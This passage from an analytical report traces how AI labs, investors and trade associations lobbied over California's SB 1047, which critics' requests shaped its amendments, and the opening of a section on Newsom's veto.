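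The associations continued to oppose the bill. O'Boyle (2024), writing for the Chamber of Progress in April, praised CalCompute but opposed the bill as a whole. On 8 May, a coalition wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee in a letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry association. The August amendments did not change these groups' position. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), dated 23 August, they told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom for a veto on the same ground.

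Most of the labs belonged to at least one of these associations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were members of TechNet, along with Amazon and Apple, according to Lovely's *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024), an article in The Nation. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Chamber of Progress's members included Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. IBM and Meta had launched the AI Alliance, which asked for a veto.

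As Transformer cautioned, a company doesn't necessarily agree with every position its trade association takes. Anthropic, for example, belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill, but told Newsom in August that the bill would probably do more good than harm. For Google and Meta, the associations are a better guide to the companies' views. Korte and Gardiner (2024) wrote in *Big Tech and the little guy*, an edition of Politico's California newsletter, that both companies had followed the bill closely for months but had mostly let TechNet and the Chamber of Progress speak for them.

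### Google, Meta and Microsoft

That changed in June, as the bill kept advancing with little resistance. Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to Assembly members and the Newsom administration. According to Korte and Gardiner, she argued that the bill would unintentionally hold back innovation while doing little about known risks. The Markup reported that Google also told lawmakers California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI. Google's formal position was "oppose unless amended", which left room to negotiate.

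Rob Sherman, a vice president and deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, sent Wiener a five-page letter on 25 June, four days after Y Combinator's. Newsom's staff and key lawmakers also received it. It was the first time Meta had spoken out on state-level AI regulation. Sherman wrote that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI. The European Audiovisual Observatory quoted his prediction that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open-source models that start-ups use, rely on standards that did not exist, and fragment regulation.

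Meta worried most about liability. According to Industry Insider's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, Sherman complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers" because a developer might be held liable for what someone else did with its model. This mattered more to Meta than to companies that kept their best models on their own servers, because Meta gave its Llama models away and people had downloaded them more than 300 million times. If the law had made open release too risky, Meta would have had to change its whole approach to AI.

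Sherman also wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kind of safety testing the bill required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He was largely right. But Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all promised at an AI summit in Seoul a month earlier to publish safety frameworks for their most powerful models. These companies evidently thought they could do some useful testing without settled benchmarks, but they were less willing to let a state attorney general judge whether they had done enough.

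Meta's letter was harsh, but the company registered only "concerns" with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, a milder position than opposition. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was blunter, writing that without open-source AI "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die".

Meta also had a direct tie to the investors' campaign because Marc Andreessen sat on its board. Meta and a16z made similar arguments about open models and liability, and a16z had a stake in both Meta's success and the start-ups that used Llama. There is no evidence that the two companies coordinated, and each had its own reasons to object.

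Microsoft's position is less clear. A lobbyist for the company told Lovely in August that it was officially neutral but would prefer a national law. But The Markup, in a passage about companies opposing the bill, grouped Microsoft with Meta and Google as tech giants that had sent lawmakers "lengthy letters". Both accounts can be true, because a company can object to a bill at length without formally opposing it. The Markup quoted nothing from Microsoft's letter, so the lobbyist's statement is the better evidence.

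### Anthropic's offer

Anthropic explained what it wanted in far more detail than any other lab. On 23 July its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The letter's heading was "support if amended", a standard phrase in Sacramento, but Dempsey stressed that Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood (Anthropic, 2024).

He wanted to keep what he called the bill's "safety core", which would require large developers to write safety plans and be honest about them, and would give them a reason to make the plans work. Anthropic had followed a similar plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for almost a year, and considered the burden reasonable for any company that could spend $100 million on a model.

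Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state could sue a developer for an inadequate plan before anything had gone wrong. Dempsey argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. The company's leaders had spent months drafting their own policy and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. A state agency with less experience might require the wrong precautions.

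Anthropic instead proposed a system based on deterrence. Each company would decide what to put in its plan. If weaknesses in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Dempsey accepted that courts would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, but he thought AI was different because developers can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic therefore disagreed with Midha, who wanted no liability for models, and with Meta.

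To make this work, Anthropic asked for six main changes:

- The state could act before any harm only if a company failed to write, publish or follow a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.
- After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken "reasonable care".
- The Frontier Model Division would disappear. The Government Operations Agency could raise the thresholds for covered models, but not lower them.
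- The bill would no longer require developers and computing companies to publish uniform prices, a rule that had nothing to do with catastrophes.
- Cloud companies would no longer have to identify customers who bought large amounts of computing power, because Anthropic said federal rules already required this.
- Protections for whistleblowers would cover only false statements about a safety plan or failures to follow it.

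Dempsey added nine changes that he called minor, though several would have made a real difference.

| Subject | July text | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|
| Test procedures | Detailed enough for an outsider to repeat | Less precision, because methods were still changing |
| Outside testers | Wording that might have barred them until someone had tested the model | Wording that removed this catch-22 |
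| Perjury | Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | No mention of perjury or criminal penalties |
| Critical harm | Included other harms of comparable severity | No catch-all, and an exception for US military and intelligence operations |
| Safety plans | Developers sent them to the Division | Developers published a redacted version and kept a copy for five years |
| Contractors' staff | Had whistleblower protections | No protections under this bill |
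| Fine-tuning | Responsibility shifted at 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Responsibility shifted at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater |
| Deleting a model | A court could order it | Developers destroyed all but a few highly secure copies |
| Safety incidents | 72 hours to report | 15 days to report |

At 2024 prices, the fine-tuning request would mainly have benefited the original developer rather than smaller companies, because the developer's responsibility would have ended sooner. At $2 per chip-hour, a company fine-tuning a $139 million model would have taken over responsibility after spending about $14 million, instead of $42 million under the July text. But Anthropic expected few companies to spend even that much on fine-tuning someone else's model, and a fixed dollar figure would have protected start-ups better as computing became cheaper.

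Anthropic promised to support the bill if the Legislature made every change it had proposed. If the Legislature made only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support it. A lab that wanted to defeat the bill probably wouldn't have written seven pages on how to fix it. But the offer also gave Anthropic a lot of leverage, because Wiener had no other major lab to turn to and needed to show that at least one AI company could accept his bill.

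People who had hoped for a strong law were disappointed. According to Lovely, Vox reported that safety groups had expected Anthropic to welcome more oversight. A researcher at a leading company told Lovely that colleagues working on safety were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Wiener liked most of the proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred.

He had good reason to be reluctant, because deterrence works only if a company expects to survive and pay for the damage it causes, and a disaster with mass casualties could cost more than a developer is worth. Dempsey wrote that companies skeptical of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril", but the public would have shared that peril. However, if the state had required the wrong tests, companies might have spent their effort on paperwork without making anyone safer. How much weight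 each danger deserves depends largely on how soon one expects models to be able to cause a catastrophe.

### Two letters on 21 August

The Appropriations Committee amended the bill on 15 August, and Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Six days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each sent a letter about the new version.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added, "we are not certain of this". Amodei thought models might enable serious misuse within one to three years. He valued the rule that companies be honest about their safety plans, since nothing then stopped them from misleading the public about those plans or their test results. He also expected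 the prospect of liability to push companies to invest in research on reducing risks.

Amodei still worried about several parts of the bill. The Government Operations Agency could issue binding requirements for auditors, which might bring back some of the prescriptive rules Anthropic had opposed. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply before any harm had occurred. The bill also kept the customer checks for cloud companies, the short deadline for reporting incidents, and broad protections for whistleblowers. Amodei thought all of this was manageable if the state used its powers carefully.

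Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. He wrote about what California should do "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted", and partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition, saying they had been slow to see the harm that burdensome rules could do. Supporters could fairly cite the letter as a favorable assessment from a company the bill would regulate, but it was not a full endorsement, and a governor looking for reasons to hesitate could have found some in it. A year later, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill on the same subject, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier effort.

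OpenAI (2024) formally opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, copied to Newsom, a week after speaking against it in The New York Times. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, thanked Wiener's staff for months of discussions and shared the aim of making powerful models safe, but he wanted the federal government to regulate them. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the necessary expertise, and that states would compete with them for the few people who understood the subject. He also warned, quoting Lofgren, that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California, and he cited Pelosi's opposition.

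Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said they would give the federal AI Safety Institute a firmer legal basis, widen access to research computing, and fund AI education. None of the bills would have required OpenAI to test a model. He suggested that states address deepfakes and biased hiring software, and help build data centers and power plants.

Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by his office. He said it was notable that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", which was nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the Board of Frontier Models, but only to argue that such matters belonged to the federal government. He did not call any test too hard or any penalty too high, and he asked for no amendments.

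Wiener overstated his case when he added that OpenAI "appears to acknowledge" that the core duties were reasonable. A company that thinks a state should not regulate something at all has no need to criticize the details. *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*, a Reuters explainer by Bensinger, also reported that OpenAI thought the bill created an uncertain legal environment, which is at least a partial criticism of its content. Wiener made stronger points when he noted that OpenAI had repeatedly promised to do the safety evaluations his bill required, and that Californians would have no data privacy law if the state had waited for Congress. In answer to OpenAI's point about national security, he also cited two of the bill's supporters, a retired Air Force general and a former assistant secretary of defense.

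Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that Washington might in theory be the best place to handle national security. But Amodei did not believe Congress would act in time, so he was willing to accept a state law. Kwon gave no date by which he expected a federal law. Wiener could negotiate with Anthropic over its requests, but no change he could have made to the bill would have satisfied OpenAI.

### Musk and the labs' employees

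Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August in a post on X. He wrote that the decision was tough and would upset some people, but that California should "probably" pass the bill. He said he had supported regulating AI for more than 20 years. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that in 2023 he had signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4.

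xAI trained large models, so Musk was supporting rules that his own company would probably have had to follow. He was also a bitter rival of OpenAI, and skeptics could suspect him of wanting to slow it down, though the bill would have slowed xAI too. His post contained no requests for changes. It probably did little to persuade Newsom, either. The Los Angeles Times reported that relations between the two men had soured as Musk moved to the right and threatened to take his companies out of California.

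Some of the labs' employees disagreed with their employers. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a statement urging Newsom to sign the bill. They included people from Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. They thought that powerful models might soon make biological weapons and cyberattacks easier, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers. The signatories were a small share of the companies' workforces, but their statement makes it harder to argue that only people who don't understand the technology could support the bill.

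DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers had already criticized the company's opposition in their own letter. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had quit his governance research job there earlier that year. He had also told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The July version of the bill would probably not have applied to a model of that size, so his example shows the kind of problem he had in mind more than what the bill would have done.

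Employees also affected the bill itself. In June, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google called for better protection for people who report dangers at AI companies, and the Assembly's privacy committee soon recommended stronger protections. The big companies said little publicly about these protections, except for Anthropic, which wanted to narrow them because it feared that employees could use them to leak trade secrets.

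### The lobbying money

The only figure that gives much idea of what the labs spent is a poor measure of their effort on SB 1047. The nearly $800,000 that Meta and Google spent in the first half of 2024 went toward lobbying the Legislature, the governor's office and state agencies on dozens of policies, according to the Los Angeles Times. One was a bill to make both companies pay news outlets for their journalism, which ended in a deal worth $250 million over five years, paid partly by the state. Another, which Newsom signed that year, restricted the feeds that social media companies show to children. Either bill could easily have mattered more to the two companies that spring than SB 1047, which covered models that nobody had trained yet.

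The figure also stops at the end of June, before the August amendments and the effort to win a veto, and it leaves out what the trade associations spent on their own lobbyists. The actual amount spent against SB 1047 could therefore have been much lower or much higher than $800,000. Technology companies spent $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters (2026). That total covers a different year and more companies, so it isn't an estimate of spending against SB 1047, but it shows how much the industry could spend.

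### Did the bill protect the large labs from competition?

Opponents often claimed that the bill would benefit the biggest AI companies. The website of the Chamber of Progress quoted a group that called it "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps with closed models". The NZ Herald reported that Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought the bill would leave the most powerful AI solely in the hands of the biggest companies. People had some reason to be suspicious, because executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress for regulation.

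The labs' positions make it unlikely that they were behind the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it, and Microsoft would not support it. Musk was the only founder of a major lab to endorse it publicly, and his company was the youngest of them and the furthest behind. A company can profit from a law it publicly opposes, but these companies did far more than make a token objection. OpenAI wrote to the governor and the whole Assembly a week before the vote, when silence would have helped the bill.

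Anthropic is the lab that most plausibly stood to gain from the bill. It already had a safety plan, and the bill would have forced its competitors to have one too. Amodei complained that some companies had none. But Anthropic had also asked the Legislature to abolish the new regulator and to let the state raise the size threshold but never lower it. Those changes would have left fewer competitors subject to the law. Of Anthropic's requests, only its fine-tuning formula might have increased the burden on smaller companies.

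The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would favor large companies, whatever its supporters intended. It said that start-ups relied on "frontier models", which faced strict duties, while large companies preferred "derivative models", which faced fewer. This is mostly backwards, because large companies were the most likely to train a covered model from scratch, while most start-ups adapted models that others had trained. The complaint was also odd because the association's own members included large companies such as Google and Meta.

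A better argument for the same conclusion concerned Meta. If the bill had persuaded Meta to keep its largest models private, companies that sold access to closed models would have faced less competition and less pressure on their prices. Sherman made a version of this argument when he warned that the market could narrow to a handful of models. The concern was reasonable, but OpenAI and Google, the companies most likely to benefit, still wanted to stop the bill.

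## Whose objections changed the bill?

Of all the critics' requests, Anthropic's most closely matched the changes Wiener made to the bill in August. The investors have a weaker claim to influence because the main changes protecting start-ups were published before Y Combinator commented publicly, and many of the investors' later objections repeated points that trade associations and open-source developers had already made. Still, the investors can reasonably claim some credit for three changes: the removal of the perjury clause, a minimum cost threshold for fine-tuning, and a small correction to the definition of a full shutdown.

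### A test for giving credit

Four questions help determine whether a person or company caused an amendment. Did they ask for the change before it was made? Does the amendment match their request in substance or wording? Did Wiener or one of the bill's sponsors cite the request as the reason? Had anyone else already asked for the same change?

Few amendments meet every test for attributing them to a particular objector. The attribution is strong if the request and the amendment match closely and Wiener or a sponsor confirmed the link. It is moderate if they match but other people had requested the same change, or if there is another good explanation. It is weak if only the timing or the general subject fits.

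This test probably favors Anthropic. Wiener wanted the company's support, and he had accused a16z and Y Combinator of distorting his bill, so he had more reason to credit Anthropic in public. Private conversations also leave little trace. A weak attribution means the evidence is thin, but the person may still have had some influence.

### Context Fund's month of talks

According to Gorrell, Chris Lengerich of Context Fund said his group's month of talks with Wiener's office in the spring had produced no amendments.

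His letter from the time is less absolute. In Context Fund's *Alternative to SB 1047*, dated 29 April, Lengerich told Wiener that "even with the small changes (appreciated)" the bill was "fundamentally awkward". LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB1047* (2024), shows that Wiener amended it on 16 April and again on 30 April, the day after the letter. Lengerich didn't say which changes he meant, so it is impossible to trace any clause to him. But his complaint is more accurate if it means that Context Fund didn't get the amendments it wanted than if it means that nothing changed.

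By then the group wanted a different bill. Lengerich asked Wiener to scrap the text and instead give legal protection to independent researchers who test AI models, so that companies could not ban them for doing it. He suggested that later laws could make companies publish benchmark results and connect their systems through open protocols, and he offered to help draft all of this. The proposal was concrete, but Wiener could not have accepted it without dropping the duties at the center of his bill.

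The letter's tone probably didn't help. Lengerich predicted a scandal like Sam Bankman-Fried's, referring to the convicted cryptocurrency founder who had donated heavily to effective altruist causes. He also told Wiener that the bill's sponsors "likely aren't being honest with you". According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), the group decided to go public because it felt Wiener's office wasn't taking the community's concerns seriously enough.

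Context Fund has a weak claim to credit for one major amendment, Wiener's removal of the Frontier Model Division in August. Lengerich had earlier objected that the bill combined a research body, a standards agency and a prosecutor without any separation of powers. But the sponsors gave a different reason for the change, and the attorney general would have done the prosecuting anyway.

### The amendments of 5 June

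Wiener made his biggest concession to start-ups before the investors' organized campaign began. On 20 May, he wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) that he had met people from start-ups, universities and the open-source community since the bill began attracting attention online. He was considering changes to the definitions of "covered model" and "derivative model". At the town hall on 30 May, he announced the $100 million floor. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer.

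The new wording appeared on 5 June, when Wiener also deleted the benchmark test. Mowshowitz, a blogger who favored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this change to the definition "severely weakens SB 1047".

Y Combinator's letter came 16 days later, so it can't have been the cause.

a16z has a slightly better claim. Its podcast came out on 6 June, a day too late, but some of its partners had been criticizing the bill in May. Bloomberg Law wrote that Wiener was "responding to the pressure" from critics who included those partners, start-up founders and engineers opposed to AI regulation. The AI Alliance had published an open letter, and Fei-Fei Li had called the proposal "troubling", two months before her article in Fortune. Newsom had also recently signaled that he would veto anything that overregulated AI, so Wiener had to think about the governor too.

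None of these accounts names anyone who asked for a $100 million floor. Wiener had already used that figure on 20 May to describe what the largest models cost. There is therefore moderate evidence that start-ups, academics and open-source developers as a group prompted the change, and weak evidence that a16z did.

Wiener wrote to the two firms on 1 July that his commitment to start-ups had "already motivated several substantive amendments", and gave the $100 million floor and the fine-tuning threshold as examples. He was right about the floor, since he had given the same reason when he announced it, but his claim about the fine-tuning threshold is weaker because he had presented that change mainly as protection for open-source developers.

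At the town hall, Wiener had promised that open-source developers would not be liable for models that other people had substantially fine-tuned. According to MultiState, the 5 June text defined "substantially" as using more than 25% of the computing power that went into the original model. Wiener also promised that the shutdown duty would not apply to openly released models. Both changes addressed the AI Alliance's complaint that companies had little control over a model once someone else downloaded it. There is strong evidence that open-source developers prompted the changes, because Wiener said he was making them for those developers, but no one group among them can be singled out.

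### The privacy committee's changes

Many of the amendments that followed in June came from staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who were trying to close loopholes. Under the 5 June text, a developer could have trained a model, copied it unaltered to other machines, and treated the copy as a derivative exempt from most of the bill's duties. The definition of a developer also excluded computing clusters, and the committee asked in its analysis whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying a cluster and training its next model there. Probably no AI company asked the committee to fix these problems.

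The committee's staff quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the limited duty exemption was unworkable, and recommended abolishing it. The Chamber had the strongest influence on this change, though it probably did not welcome the result. Midha also criticized the exemption, but the staff did not cite a16z. They added their own argument that it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as risky.

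The Chamber had more success with the shutdown duty. It had told the committee that the exceptions in the 5 June text were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", and the staff replaced them with the shorter definition that remained in the July text. The staff also described the duty as a source of "constant consternation for the open-source community", so the Chamber and that community share the credit.

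It is harder to say who was behind the change to the fine-tuning threshold. The committee replaced the 25% rule with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This made little difference for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, because the new figure was 30% of the original computing power, but for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP it was only 3%, so responsibility would have passed to the company fine-tuning it much sooner. The staff explained why the state should be able to revise the figure from 2027, but not why they preferred a fixed number or whether anyone had requested one.

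The committee approved these changes on 18 June, three days before Y Combinator published its letter. The founders were objecting to what was left.

The founders' letter arrived in time for the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 July, but any effect it had on the bill's text came later. The 3 July version met none of their main requests. It still made developers responsible for guarding against misuse, and it kept the computing threshold, the shutdown duty and the perjury clause. It did base penalties on the cost of computing power alone, rather than on nearly all development costs. But penalties were not among the founders' four main concerns, and Wiener had already promised the privacy committee that he would restructure enforcement with the Judiciary Committee.

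### What changed on 15 August

The changes made in the Assembly Appropriations Committee went much further. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund explained them one by one in the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares them with earlier requests.

| Provision before | Provision after | Who had asked | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
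| Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | Developers filed statements of compliance, with no mention of perjury | California Chamber of Commerce in March, Y Combinator in June, Anthropic in July, a16z in August | Strong for the opponents together, moderate at most for any one of them |
| The Frontier Model Division oversaw developers | The Government Operations Agency took over its three main tasks | Anthropic; Context Fund and a16z had criticized the Division | Moderate to strong for Anthropic; saving money was another motive |
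| The state could seek penalties for any violation | It could generally do so only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat | Anthropic | Strong |
| Developers gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Developers took "reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of their safety plans | Anthropic; a16z had called the old standard vague | Strong for Anthropic, weak for a16z |
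| Fine-tuning counted at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever it cost | It also had to cost at least $10 million | Anthropic proposed the figure; a16z complained that there was no floor | Moderate for both |
| Developers and cloud companies had to publish uniform prices | No such duty | Anthropic, and start-ups that Calvin did not name | Strong for Anthropic |
| Guidance for auditors was voluntary | Auditors faced binding regulations, and penalties for knowingly making false statements | No company is known to have asked | None for the investors or the labs |
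| Developers sent safety plans and audit reports to the Division | Developers published them with redactions; the attorney general could see the full versions | Anthropic, for safety plans | Strong |
| Developers specified their tests before training | Developers recorded their tests before release | Anthropic wanted less rigid rules on testing; the Chamber had complained about judgments before training | Moderate for both |
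| The Department of Technology ran CalCompute | The University of California would run it | **Promised in June** to the privacy committee | Strong for the committee |
| The Board of Frontier Models had five members | It had nine, with more technical experts | **Promised in June**, in general terms | Moderate for the committee |
| Harm from publicly accessible information did not count | It counted unless an ordinary person could reasonably find the information | **Promised in June**, in general terms | Strong for the committee |

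Wiener said the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024). *SB 1047 is Amended*, an article in bill critic Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, said that Wiener had adopted many of Anthropic's amendments.

But even some of the strong matches are not exact. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to act before any harm if a company failed to write or follow a safety plan. The amended bill did not let the state seek a penalty for that alone, so Wiener gave up more than Anthropic had asked. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply if the violation threatened irreparable injury. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* and Silicon Republic oversimplified when they reported that the attorney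 general could no longer sue before a catastrophe. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* also listed bodily harm, property damage and theft as grounds for a suit, none of which had to reach the scale of a catastrophe.

The idea behind "reasonable care" also predated Anthropic's letter. Wiener had pointed out in May that California law already required developers to take reasonable care. The June text listed factors for juries to consider, such as how rigorous a developer's safety plan was and how it compared with those of similar companies. Anthropic persuaded Wiener to make reasonable care the bill's own standard and to tie it to the quality of the plan.

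The Division may have been dropped partly to save money. Wiener told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, given the state's budget deficit. A new office is an obvious target for savings, although developers' fees were supposed to cover the Division's costs. The deficit explains the other amendments much less well, since removing the perjury clause, for example, would have saved the state very little.

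### Where the investors have a claim

The perjury clause was the investors' best-known target, but others attacked it too. The Chamber's coalition had objected to it in March, and Lengerich complained in June that no one could safely swear to predictions about a general-purpose technology. Y Combinator then turned the clause into the warning about prison that spread across the internet. When Wiener's office announced the change, it said that opponents had misrepresented the provision, which suggests that the publicity mattered. Wiener still thought the warning was false, but the clause frightened founders and was no longer worth defending. The investors probably did more than anyone else to bring that about, although Anthropic's request would have been reason enough for the change.

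The change also made less difference than the campaign's warnings implied. Calvin wrote that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still apply to the new statements.

The investors have about as good a claim as Anthropic to have influenced the change on fine-tuning. Anthropic had suggested $10 million, but as part of a formula that would have moved responsibility away from the original developer sooner. Wiener instead used it as an additional minimum, so that a company became responsible for a fine-tuned model only if it used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million, as Morgan Lewis explained. That is closer to what Andreessen Horowitz had objected to in its letter of 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which complained that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" and that the Division might later extend it to more start-ups.

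The new floor would have made no immediate difference, because at 2024 prices a company would have spent far more than $10 million to reach the FLOP threshold. The floor would have protected companies only if the price fell below about 48 cents per chip-hour, or if the state lowered the FLOP threshold after 2027. But a16z was worried about both of those developments, and no agency could change the floor.

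Others also pressed for changes like this one. Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, described an "open and constructive dialogue" with Wiener's team about the bill's effects on open source. On 8 August it sent a letter criticizing the bill with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. These groups may have influenced another August amendment, under which a company counted only its own fine-tuning toward the threshold, not work someone else had done on an open model before releasing it. Calvin said the change was made because of open-source developers' needs but did not name anyone.

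The change closest in wording to an Andreessen Horowitz objection was much smaller. The final text closed a gap in the shutdown definition that the firm had pointed out in August. The firm had asked first and the fix matched its complaint exactly, but Calvin's overview didn't mention the correction, and anyone who read the definition closely could have found the gap. The case for crediting the firm with this change is therefore moderate.

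### What they asked for and did not get

Anthropic lost on the customer checks, the reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower protections that Amodei complained about in August, and on at least one other point. The Government Operations Agency received the power to revise the size thresholds, and Calvin mentioned no rule against lowering them. His overview also doesn't list the removal of the catch-all category of critical harm, so that category appears to have stayed. Anthropic did get a small concession on whistleblowers, since contractors no longer had to set up their own reporting process and could use the developer's.

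The investors failed to win a more basic change, which was to free developers from responsibility for other people's misuse. The amended bill still placed duties on developers, though it now made clear that they were responsible only for harm their model had caused or "materially enabled". A developer would not have been liable if an attacker could have done the same damage just as easily without the model.

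The threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the founders' other main target, stayed in place. Andreessen Horowitz had also objected to regulating developers who never sold their models, but the duties still began before training. The firm had called the penalties "massive". The maximum rates remained 10% and 30%, although the state could now use them in fewer cases. The firm had also complained that auditors lacked settled standards, and Wiener responded to the wider problem of auditing with more regulation.

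### The missing proposals

Wiener complained in his letter that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal, but he also said that he appreciated "many of the substantive points" that a16z and its founders had raised.

His complaint was still mostly fair. Y Combinator did not say in its letter what its "balanced approach" would look like in law. A month later, Andreessen Horowitz went further in a 14-page letter, citing individual sections, identifying real gaps, and urging Wiener to "seriously reconsider" the perjury clause. But unlike Anthropic ten days earlier, the firm offered no replacement text and did not say which amendments would end its opposition.

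The investors could answer that proposing edits would have implied that the bill was worth saving. A firm that thinks the law should not regulate models at all has little to gain from improving the wording of a bill that does. Other opponents took the same view. Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). That is a coherent reason for not negotiating, but it left Wiener to guess what the investors might accept, while Anthropic had given him a list of edits.

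### Did the campaign help Anthropic get its terms?

Wiener was reluctant to drop penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm, but he did so within about three weeks of Anthropic's letter. The company's arguments may have persuaded him. The public fight could also have made Anthropic's support more valuable, because the more opponents he had, the more he needed an AI company to say that the bill was workable.

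There is some evidence for this second explanation. In July Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is". Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) described a burst of op-eds, white papers and open letters, including a16z's, in a single week in early August. The committee amended the bill two days after that article. Slashdot's *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote*, which reproduced part of a TechCrunch report, said that lawmakers "bent slightly to that pressure" and adopted amendments from Anthropic "and other opponents". Wiener explained to KQED that he wanted to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor, which also implies that he thought those chances were in danger.

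The August opposition can't be the whole explanation. Wiener had said at Y Combinator's event on 25 July that he was open to some of Anthropic's proposals, before a16z's letter, Li's article or any of the letters from Congress. The investors' campaign in June and July might have made him more willing to compromise by then, but so might Google, Meta, the trade associations and Newsom's warning about overregulation. He had also been amending the bill since the spring, so accepting a reasonable request was in character for him.

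The most likely account is that Anthropic determined the content of most of the August amendments, while the wider opposition made Wiener more willing to accept them. The investors were a loud part of that opposition, but no document shows how much they influenced him, and he never said he accepted Anthropic's terms because of the investors' campaign.

### Why the investors still opposed the bill

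The amendments did not win a16z over. Martin Casado called them "window dressing" that "don't address the real issues", SC Magazine reported. This was unfair to some of the changes, since the bill no longer mentioned perjury and start-ups had a permanent floor for fine-tuning. But his firm mainly objected to making developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and the amended bill still did that.

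Andrew Ng, who ran an AI investment fund and taught at Stanford, told KQED that he was glad to see the bill become "less bad", but he still thought the law should regulate particular uses of AI and not the technology itself. He also feared that even the threat of a lawsuit from the attorney general would discourage large companies from sharing their models with smaller ones.

Some opponents thought Wiener had listened to the wrong people. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance". He thought they might appease a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. He overlooked the fine-tuning rules and CalCompute's move to the University of California. But he was right that most of the changes followed requests from a company that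 kept its own models closed.

By August there was also very little trust left. From the New World complained that the changes "should have come in April" and would have if Wiener had been trying to improve the bill. This complaint ignored the concessions he made in June, but Lengerich had expressed a similar frustration after his month of talks.

The most serious remaining objection concerned large open models. Hyperdimensional called the bill "a kind of purgatory" for them, and the change to a reasonable care standard did not entirely solve the problem. If someone used a modified version of an open model to cause a disaster, a court could still have judged the original developer's precautions afterwards.

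## What reasons did Newsom give for the veto, and do they hold up?

Newsom's main stated reason for the veto was that SB 1047 judged AI models by their size rather than by their danger. Experts he appointed later confirmed that size is a flawed measure. But a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which used the same computing threshold and exempted smaller companies from most of its duties, so this objection alone probably did not decide the veto. His public remarks and record suggest he worried more about how much the bill demanded of an industry he wanted to keep in California.

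### What he said before deciding

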